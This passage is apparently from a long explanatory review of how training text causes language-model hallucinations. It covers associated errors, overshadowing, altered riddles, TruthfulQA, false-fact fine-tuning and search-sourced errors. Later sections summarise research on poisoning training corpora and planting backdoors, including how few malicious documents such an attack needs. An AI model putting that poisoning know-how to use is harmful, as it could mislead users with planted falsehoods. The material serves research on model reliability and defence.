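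The planted questions improved accuracy because they came with their correct answers. Density measures how close a question's text is to other text, so copies with wrong answers would have raised density just as much. The second experiment did not measure accuracy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore show that nearby text can matter a great deal, but not that users could use a density estimate to decide which answers to check.

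### When the association is the cause of the error

Frequency and density can fail as warnings because they miss the relevant fact. A strong link in the training data can also lead a model to the wrong answer. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago, where he taught law. A model that has learned this link can use it to answer correctly where he taught, but it can also wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".

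*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines an associated hallucination as a false answer produced by a strong learned link between the subject and the wrong answer. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned little about the subject and gives a generic answer, as it might if it said "Portland" when asked where an obscure Brenda Johnston was born. The paper uses the claim that Obama studied in Chicago as an example of a correct answer, but he attended universities in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

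The researchers studied the two kinds of error with 12,293 questions about people in Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered by always choosing the most probable next token, and the researchers checked the answers against Wikidata.

The researchers next tested how much each wrong answer depended on the person named in the question. Earlier research suggests that a model's early layers gather information about the name, and its middle layers then carry some of it to the last position in the sentence, where the upper layers use it to produce the answer. Information moves between positions through attention, which lets the computation for one token draw on others. The researchers blocked this flow of information from the name, ran the model again, and compared the probabilities of its possible next tokens with the original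 ones.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution after blocking, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log2(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log2(Q/M)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If the model is choosing between two answers, the divergence is 0.53 when blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, and below 0.01 when it lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.5 to 0.4.

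Wrong answers counted as associated hallucinations if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated. Mistral's totals were similar. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below that average.

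Further tests supported the view that associated hallucinations arise in much the same way as correct answers. Scrambling the model's representation of the name, or of the last position, disrupted correct answers and associated hallucinations about equally, and unassociated hallucinations much less. These tests matter because the researchers had not used them to define the classes.

### Which errors the usual signals detect

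Cheang and colleagues then tested how well six signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. Three were probes of the model's internal states. The others were the probability of the answer's tokens, the person's popularity (measured by Wikipedia page views), and agreement among five answers sampled at temperature 0.7. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
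|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All six signals detect unassociated hallucinations well. For associated hallucinations, token probability and page views are no better than guessing, and even the best probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one in almost a third of pairs.

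The difference is probably due partly to how the researchers defined the classes. An answer that depends strongly on the name tends to have a concentrated probability distribution, so selecting errors that depend on the name also tends to select confident ones. That makes token probability's failure to detect them less surprising. But the test does show that there are a substantial number of these errors and that several signals all fail to detect them. A user who combined page views with token probability would still miss many of them.

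Training a model to refuse doubtful questions also worked poorly for associated hallucinations. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those in the unassociated class but only 28% of those in the associated class, close to the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions in that class.

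These results come from two small models and four kinds of question about people. Each question was a sentence to complete, and neither model reasoned before answering. The exact rates may therefore be very different in a current assistant.

### Does popularity still predict accuracy?

Mallen and colleagues had found that models answer more accurately about popular subjects. Cheang and colleagues present their results as contradicting this link between popularity and hallucination, since associated hallucinations mostly concern popular people. They divided the people into three groups by page views. Llama's answers for the most and least popular groups were as follows:

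| Group | Correct | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |

Accuracy is ten times as high in the most popular group, which agrees with the earlier finding. Page views also separate right from wrong answers quite well over the whole set. Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors and unassociated ones 84%. The AUROC for all errors together is the average of the two separate values, weighted by these shares:

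0.16 × 0.48 + 0.84 × 0.87 = 0.81

This is much better than the 0.6 for the wording of questions in the RedPajama study. One likely reason is that page views are specific to one person, while n-gram counts include every common phrase in the question. Another is that the people in Wikidata range from very famous to almost unknown, and a signal that varies more can more easily separate right answers from wrong ones.

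Popularity is still a poor reason to trust a single answer, since 48% of answers in the most popular group were wrong. Even a perfect detector of unassociated hallucinations would leave 14 wrong answers in that group for every 52 right ones, so about one in five of the remaining answers would be false. Associated hallucinations make up about 1% of errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular one. A user who asks mainly about famous people will therefore see fewer errors, but token probability will miss a larger share of them.

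### How one part of a question overrides another

The Obama error can also be described as neglect of the word "born". That word should have led the model away from Chicago, but the link between Obama and Chicago was stronger. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing, in which the dominant conditions in a question suppress the others. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The answer fits "famous" and "North Korea" but not "singer".

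The follow-up reproduced the effect in models trained on artificial statements. Imagine that a corpus completes "Happy New" with "Year" many times and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day" only a few times. A model suffers from overshadowing if it sees "Happy Groundhog" and answers "Year". The researchers built many pairs of this kind from random tokens and varied two properties of the data:

P = number of common statements / number of rare statements

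L = (length of the shared words + length of the distinguishing words) / length of the distinguishing words

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they treat "singer" as the distinguishing word and the other six words as shared, so L is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. They measured the error by comparing how often the common answer appears in the wrong and the right place:

R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

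If the model gives "Year" after "Happy New" 90% of the time and after "Happy Groundhog" 45% of the time, R is 0.5. The experiments found that R rises with the logarithm of P:

R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Formulas of the same form hold for L and for the number of parameters in the model. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, whether the ratio goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. The relation can hold only over a limited range, since a logarithm grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1.

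The models made these errors by applying a common pattern where a rarer one was correct. False text in the corpus was not the cause, because none of the training statements conflicted with another. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language. In one set, five events were in Dubai and one was in Istanbul, and models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. The formulas fitted to the random-token data predicted the error rates on such tasks with an average relative error of 8%, but using them requires the exact ratio of common to rare statements, which nobody can count precisely in a natural corpus.

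Information can be overshadowed even when it is common in the training data. The researchers asked OLMo to name someone who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity, and it answered with Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 relevant mentions without the negation in its training corpus and 7,265 with it, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. A user who looked up either count would have found plenty of text.

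The finding that larger models overshadow more is compatible with the evidence that they recall more rare facts, because R measures how far one answer intrudes on another, not overall accuracy. The experiments, whose largest model had 13 billion parameters, do not show that a large assistant makes more such errors in normal use.

Overshadowing also suggests a test that a user can apply to a single answer: remove a condition from the question and see whether the answer changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that a Qwen chat model, asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. If the model gives the same name without the word "African", that word probably had little influence. Their automated version compares the probability of each possible next token y under the full question X and under a shortened question X′:

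log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

A negative difference means that the deleted words made the token less likely. The method uses these differences to find neglected words and then favours the tokens that depend on them. On a test that asks for a familiar proverb with an unusual last word, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 28.8% to 41.9%, so the model still often gave the familiar ending. An answer that stays the same with or without the extra condition is only a warning, since the most famous person in a field may also satisfy that condition.

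### Familiar puzzles with unfamiliar answers

Altered puzzles make this problem easy to check. If someone changes a detail that affects the answer to a famous puzzle, the well-known solution becomes wrong, even though the many copies of the puzzle and its solution in the training data would suggest that the model's answer is reliable.

The idea behind these tests comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which argued that training to predict the next word has lasting effects on a model's behaviour, even on tasks that look nothing like prediction. If so, a model should do better when the correct output is probable text and when the task is common. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), examined whether the same was true of OpenAI's o1, which had additional training in reasoning but probably still learned to predict text first.

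*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) included such reasoning models in a test with 97 well-known puzzles. One puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some thought. The researchers changed the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

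Every model did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 88% to 74%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, fell from 75% to 20%. Four people checked the solutions for traces of the original puzzles. They found that o1 had wrongly used material from the original in 38 of its 97 solutions. Of those 38, 22 were wrong answers that followed the original solution almost exactly.

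To test whether the models failed because they could not solve even the easy puzzles, the researchers rewrote 64 of these puzzles with the same logic in a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who change teams. On the rewritten versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 55% to 66%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The improvement for o3 amounts to only about three puzzles, but all nine models in this comparison did better, so resemblance to a famous puzzle caused at least some of the errors.

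*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, where they often repeated the familiar solution with confidence. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped, but the models still did worse on the variants.

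More recently, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet for *The Riddle Riddle* and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle needs no trick. Nine models answered each riddle ten times with their reasoning modes off. They got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were still a trick. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the originals.

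The table compares some of the models in the two studies. The sets of puzzles differ, so only the drop within each row is meaningful.

| Model | Study | Reasoning before the answer | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Malek and colleagues | No | 75% | 20% |
| o1 | Malek and colleagues | Yes | 87% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Malek and colleagues | Yes | 94% | 63% |
| o3 | Malek and colleagues | Yes | 88% | 74% |
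| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fascendini and colleagues | No | 99% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fascendini and colleagues | No | 91% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fascendini and colleagues | No | 81% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fascendini and colleagues | No | 98% | 91% |

Reasoning seems to help, since the models that reasoned did better on the altered puzzles in the first study. But those models were also mostly newer, and the riddle study did not repeat its test with reasoning switched on. Some of the altered riddles are also odd questions. A reader asked how someone managed to arrive on Sunday and leave on Monday might look for a catch. The gap remained, though, even when the researchers accepted alternative answers that made logical sense.

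Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the words and comparing its continuation with the real text. Better recall went with higher accuracy on the original riddle and lower accuracy on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. On an altered riddle, that increase would lower a 50% chance of a right answer to about 43%.

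The two studies in the table did not measure the models' confidence, so they do not show whether token probabilities would have flagged the errors. They do show that memorisation can help a model answer one question but cause it to get another that looks almost identical wrong. Memorising a riddle does not always cause errors on the altered version, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, but Claude got 30% of the altered versions right and Gemini got 91%.

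## Misconceptions, fiction and trolling in the training text

Many of the errors described so far can arise from true text. Barack Obama taught in Chicago, and the horse in the original riddle is called Sunday. But the training corpus also contains a great deal of false text. If people write a false claim often enough, its frequency in the training data and the model's confidence can both make a wrong answer look reliable. Removing all the false text would remove this cause of hallucinations but not end them, since models also make errors after training on error-free data.

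People write false things for different reasons, and the reason affects how easily a reader or a model could recognise the text as false.

| Kind of false text | Why people write it | Example | Clues in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere misconception | They believe it | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Few, because it reads like a true statement |
| Fiction | To tell a story | Robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics | Usually many, such as characters and a plot |
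| Joke or trolling | To amuse or provoke | Glue keeps the cheese on a pizza | Often few in the post itself |
| Planted claim | To mislead readers or models | Medical misinformation inserted into a corpus | Few, because the writer wants it to look genuine |

A base model has to predict all of this text. If the text that follows a question could come from several kinds of writing k, the probability of a false answer is

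P(false | question) = Σ P(k | question) × P(false | k, question), over all kinds k

Suppose a question about broken mirrors has a 60% chance of coming from a reference work and a 40% chance of coming from folklore. If 5% of the answers in reference works and 90% of those in folklore are false, the probability of a false answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39. If a user rewords the question to sound more like folklore, raising that chance to 80%, the probability of a false answer rises to 0.73, even though the facts about mirrors haven't changed. A model that produces these numbers is predicting text correctly.

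### Misconceptions and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The researchers wrote questions to provoke imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. They contrast these with mistakes such as GPT-3's answer that 1241 × 123 is 14,812 (it is 152,643). People don't often write that wrong answer, so a model that predicts its training text better should make fewer such mistakes. But it should repeat popular misconceptions more often.

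To build the test, the researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. They tried these on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarded the ones it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without trying them on the model. The 817 questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracy theories and fiction. One asks what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

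The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, did best and was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

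The researchers also looked at the probabilities directly. They computed how likely each model was to produce each of a list of true and false reference answers, and took the share that went to the true ones:

score = Σ p(true answers | question) / Σ p(all reference answers | question)

No model did significantly better than random guessing, and larger models again did worse. On these questions, the probability a model assigned to a text did not indicate whether the text was true.

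The misconceptions themselves are the most likely cause of most of the errors. To test for other causes of the decline with size, such as unusual wording that happened to confuse larger models, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, and the decline also appeared in the GPT-Neo/J models, which the researchers had not used to select the questions.

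TruthfulQA has several flaws. The researchers discarded questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so GPT-3's score of 58% doesn't estimate how often it was truthful in normal use. The test also counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model could score 100% without answering any questions. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of the reference answers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve its score by learning that the right answer is often "no".

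The finding that larger models are less truthful comes from models with little or no post-training to make them truthful. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that newer models did better but still scored far below the human participant. These included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A high score from a 2026 model would be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and may be in its training corpus. The model may have learned the corrections to these misconceptions and still repeat others.

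### What a base model writes when nobody knows the answer

Some people write down misconceptions and others write down correct answers, but for some requests all the existing text is made up. In a 2024 exchange, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth responded to Oleg Trott, who had suggested instructing a very capable model to do what a chosen person, after careful thought, would have wanted it to do. Wentworth objected that a base model would produce whatever text would probably follow the instruction if it appeared on the internet, rather than carry it out.

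Trott replied that this was technically true, but that one could just as well call people clumps of molecules that follow physical laws. A more charitable description is that a model absorbs the explicit and tacit knowledge of millions of authors, and a better learning algorithm would absorb it better.

Wentworth assumed for the sake of argument that models absorb this knowledge, but argued that a base model uses it only to predict text. A perfect simulation of the molecules in a person picking an apple still shows a person picking an apple. Similarly, a perfect prediction of the text under the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory" would be a story rather than notes from a real prompt factory, because anything with that title on today's internet is fiction. A more capable base model would be more likely to recognise the title as the start of fiction.

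A model trained on the internet can still be trusted with some requests. Wentworth's example is a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Many pages contain one and people seldom fake them, so a base model should usually give a correct proof, especially at a low temperature. Blueprints for a working fusion power plant are at the other extreme. Nobody yet knows how to build such a plant, so any blueprints on the internet are fictional or wrong, and those a base model produces should be too.

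A low temperature helps with the proofs about primes because it favours whichever answer is already most common. If 95% of the probability is on correct proofs, a temperature of 0.5 raises their share to 99.7% (treating each answer as a single token). But if a popular misconception leaves only 30% of the probability on the true answer, the same setting lowers its share to 16%.

Both views can be tested, because AI systems have since solved problems that no human had solved. Post-trained models have produced correct proofs for open mathematical problems, and some of these proofs have passed Lean, a program that checks every step. An open problem has no correct proof for a model to copy, so the most likely text after a request for one should be a faulty attempt.

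These results limit Wentworth's argument to base models but don't refute it. Wentworth had already said that a model able to do what nobody can yet do would, to that extent, be a flawed predictor of text. Post-training deliberately moves a model away from what people would probably have written by rewarding correct solutions. Trott was right that models absorb knowledge they can put to new uses, but it takes training with rewards, and not just that knowledge, to explain why a model would solve an open problem instead of imitating a failed attempt.

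Mathematicians can accept a proof that Lean has checked, regardless of how confident the model is or how much its training data covers the problem. No program can check the design of a whole fusion plant in this way, and developers can't easily reward correct designs they can't recognise. A post-trained model's fluent blueprints may therefore still be closer to fiction than to engineering.

### Whether models learn which sources to rely on

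A model could avoid many false answers by learning which kinds of writing are accurate, and Joshi and colleagues propose that models do learn this. Accurate writers on different subjects share features, such as a formal style and agreement with certain facts, and representing these writers as a group helps a model predict their text. The researchers call these shared features a truthful persona. They propose that a model answers truthfully when the question suggests that a truthful writer will answer it.

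They tested this idea on Alpaca, an open model trained to follow instructions. They trained a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful, using the model's internal states as it processed the question, before it began to answer. The best probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%, which is only moderately accurate but better than guessing. The style of a question, or a false assumption in it, therefore probably affects whether the answer is truthful.

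Next, they fine-tuned Alpaca on answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. They also tested it on 83 questions from a separate set about misconceptions. The table shows how often human judges rated the answers truthful.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Other TruthfulQA questions | Separate misconception set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 54% |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 58% | 59% |
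| False answers from TruthfulQA | 7% | 31% |
| Answers to ordinary trivia | 15% | 45% |

Training on the true answers made the model much more truthful on TruthfulQA, but training on ordinary trivia did not, so general practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement. On the separate set, the gain was only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Alpaca may have learned a habit that suits TruthfulQA, such as rejecting the assumption in a question. The evidence that the effect of training carries over is stronger for the false answers, which clearly lowered truthfulness on both sets.

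To test what kind of corpus produces a truthful persona, the researchers trained small models from scratch on equations by imaginary authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so an author might combine 3 and 2 to get 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one corpus, some authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, different authors were reliable on different operators. Only models trained on the first corpus predicted that an author who had been truthful about some operators would be truthful about new ones. A model can therefore learn to distinguish reliable writers from unreliable ones in general, but only if the same writers tend to be reliable on many subjects.

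*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) examined whether a source's past reliability also affects how much a model later learns from it. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on statements that a random string, such as "xyz", stands for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random-string tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, but no questions that could show which were useful.

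The model made more use of the new statements that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. But when the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did even better on statements with a tag it had never seen before. The researchers could not explain this result.

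In this experiment, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data, even if it is wrong about the world. If thousands of websites repeat a misconception, a source that also repeats it will help a model predict their text, while a source that corrects it may not. Learning from agreement could therefore protect a model from isolated false claims, but not from popular ones.

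Source labels can also affect what a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies and measured how much knowledge they retained. Adding junk data, made up of facts that were rarely repeated, reduced how much the models learned about the useful facts, which appeared many times. Labelling the text with its source, such as wikipedia.org, reduced this loss. Such labels help a model identify sources that repeat claims, whether or not the claims are true. A model could therefore learn false claims from a website that often repeats them as readily as it learns facts from an encyclopedia.

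### Training on documents that are false

Researchers can measure the effect of false text more directly by writing some and training a model on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible (a golfer decided not to change leagues) to egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treated it as true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and usually fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time.

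The models used the claims as well as repeating them. A model trained on documents that gave the normal temperature for baking a cake as 450°F, instead of 350°F, used the higher temperature in related tasks. The models usually kept to most of the claims even when a prompt warned that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against the claims over four turns. Longer reasoning did not consistently correct the models either. In tests, Qwen3-32B changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The models held the egregious claims less consistently. One trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

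Training typically began to instill the false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped with the egregious ones. The probability that the model assigned to a false claim before this training explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. The effect was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

The researchers got similar results whether they attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, so the documents' apparent credibility made little difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a source's record does matter, but their tags predicted perfectly which statements were useful, and the model had just seen many examples of this. Well-known names in ordinary text are a much weaker clue than those tags.

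Even an explicit warning had little effect on the plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues added different statements to the training text and then tested the models without them:

| Addition to the training text | Effect on plausible claims | Effect on egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the document is synthetic and false | Little or none | Weaker |
| The note and a list of the false parts | Little or none | Weaker |
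| An instruction to pretend, in a document | Weaker on a demanding test | Did not take hold |
| An instruction to pretend, in a chat | Did not take hold | Did not take hold |

When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily detected the warning notes and classified the documents as false. But training raised the probability of the false text that followed each note, and this change carried over to their answers to ordinary questions. The researchers suggest that an instruction to pretend works better because the model learns the claim as part of a role and drops that role when the instruction is absent.

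Fiction may be relatively harmless for a similar reason, since a story has its own setting and characters. But novels appear in training data as documents rather than chats, and in documents the instruction to pretend did not fully stop models from learning the plausible claims as true, so how well a model separates fiction from fact is a separate question.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured this in Qwen3-8B. They asked the model whether something was real or fictional and recorded the probability it gave to "real". They then computed

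separation = average p("real") for real things − average p("real") for fictional things

A value of 1 means a perfect distinction and 0 means none. The original model was good at telling real things from both well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, and things the researchers had invented, such as a river called the Ondari. After training on documents about a single false claim, it lost some of its ability to tell real things from the researchers' inventions. Training on one falsehood can make a model worse at recognising others, at least when the model is small and the training is concentrated.

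A model's internal states may not reveal that a claim it learned in training is false. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activity in the middle layers into words. When the original Qwen model had a false claim in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translation more often than usual. In a model trained on documents that asserted the claim, they appeared no more often than for true facts. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, and it classified most of the learned falsehoods as true. A probe trained specifically to find such falsehoods detected most of them but often missed the plausible ones, which users are also least likely to notice.

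These experiments exaggerate some of the conditions in a normal corpus by concentrating thousands of consistent documents at the end of training, whereas popular misconceptions on the web appear alongside corrections. But they show that a model can learn a false claim so thoroughly that reasoning, argument and some internal signals fail to expose it.

### Claims planted to mislead

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to add false claims to a training corpus. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) simulated such an attack on the Pile. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a corpus of 300 billion tokens, that would be 3 million tokens. This is within the range that Slocum and colleagues needed to teach a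 single claim by fine-tuning, but the two methods are too different to suggest a common threshold.

Measuring malicious documents as a percentage of the training data can make an attack on a large corpus seem harder than it is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed nearly the same. The largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of documents made up a share of it about 1/43 as large.

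These attacks created backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The result may not hold for false claims. A backdoor can use a trigger that rarely appears in normal text, but a false claim about a common disease contradicts many true documents in the training data. The number of documents needed to plant such a claim may therefore grow with the amount of true text.

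Obscure subjects are especially vulnerable to planted false documents. Suppose a corpus has 50 genuine documents about a rare drug and somebody adds 500 false ones. The drug's training frequency rises elevenfold, so it looks much better documented, but ten out of eleven documents about it are false. Counting how often the drug and the model's answer appear together would not help, because the planted documents would increase that count too.

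A hoax shows how little it can take to mislead a chatbot. In 2024, a group of scientists published findings online about "bixonimania", an invented disease that supposedly affects the eyes after computer use. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* recounts that they also made up the authors and named the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad as funders. Several popular chatbots presented the disease as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some human researchers missed the jokes too. The chatbots' answers alone do not show whether they learned the claim in training or found it by searching the web.

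### When a search supplies the false text

Whether a falsehood comes from training or from a search affects which signals could reveal it. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which place an AI-written answer above some search results. One answer advised users whose cheese slipped off their pizza to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an apparent joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Fortune also reported that another answer recommended eating rocks for their minerals, apparently because of a satirical article in the Onion.

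Google's blog post *AI Overviews* attributes these errors to pages found through web search, though the errors are often cited as examples of what models learn from bad training data. The feature bases its answers on the top search results, so it doesn't rely only on what the model learned in training. Google said that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the answer became famous, and few pages discussed the question seriously. One page that addressed it was a copy of the satirical article on a geological software company's website. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, which had sarcastic posts as well as useful ones.

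How often a topic appears in the training data can't reveal an error of this kind. The corpus may contain millions of pages about pizza, but the answer depended on one joke that the search found. The model's confidence may not help either, because a model that closely follows a page can give its words a high probability whether or not the page is serious. Google responded by limiting the use of satire, humour and user-written posts in these answers, which changes the sources instead of the model.

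9to5Google reported that AI Overviews had begun to recommend glue on pizza again, using news articles about the original incident as sources. Those articles mentioned the advice only to ridicule it, but they also increased the number of pages on which "pizza" and "glue" appear together. AI Overviews link to their sources, so a user who opened one could see that the article was making fun of the advice.

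## Token probabilities: when they match accuracy and why

False text can make a model confident in a wrong answer, but if the model is calibrated, a user can still judge from its confidence how likely an answer is to be wrong. On many sets of questions, base models are close to calibrated without being trained for it, and researchers can explain why fairly well. Post-training often makes them less calibrated. A related theory connects confidence with training frequency by showing that a base model whose probabilities match its training text will produce false answers at a rate that depends on how many facts the text mentions only once.

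### Reading confidence from tokens

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because the answer is a single token. A program runs the model on the question and its lettered options and reads the probability of each letter. Suppose "A" gets 0.48, "B" gets 0.16, "C" and "D" get 0.08 each, and the other 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't options. Dividing 0.48 by the four letters' total of 0.80 gives "A" a confidence of 0.60.

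For an answer of several tokens, researchers often use the length-averaged log-probability, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Averaging can obscure low probabilities on the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct. For example, a ten-token sentence giving someone's birthday might have eight tokens of routine wording at 0.99 each and the day and month at 0.1 each. The whole sentence then has a probability of about 1%, but the geometric mean is 0.63. The score can help rank answers, but it isn't the probability that an answer is right.

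A third measure, P(True), uses the probability of a single token, however long the answer is. It is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. The model has usually written the proposed answer itself.

### Multiple choice before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

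The question format affected results even on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues had found that the probabilities models gave to true and false reference answers were no better than guessing at picking out the true ones, and that larger models did worse. When the prompt included lettered options, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration and no decline with size. This may be because a list of options makes the text look like a quiz, where the correct answer usually follows, while a question about broken mirrors on its own could just as easily introduce folklore.

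P(True) also worked on open-ended questions, including trivia, arithmetic and programming problems. It was well calibrated when the prompt contained examples of judged answers, though the examples improved calibration more than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Models tended to rate their own answers too highly. Results improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the same question.

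The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training. They were still somewhat informative on new kinds of question, but poorly calibrated.

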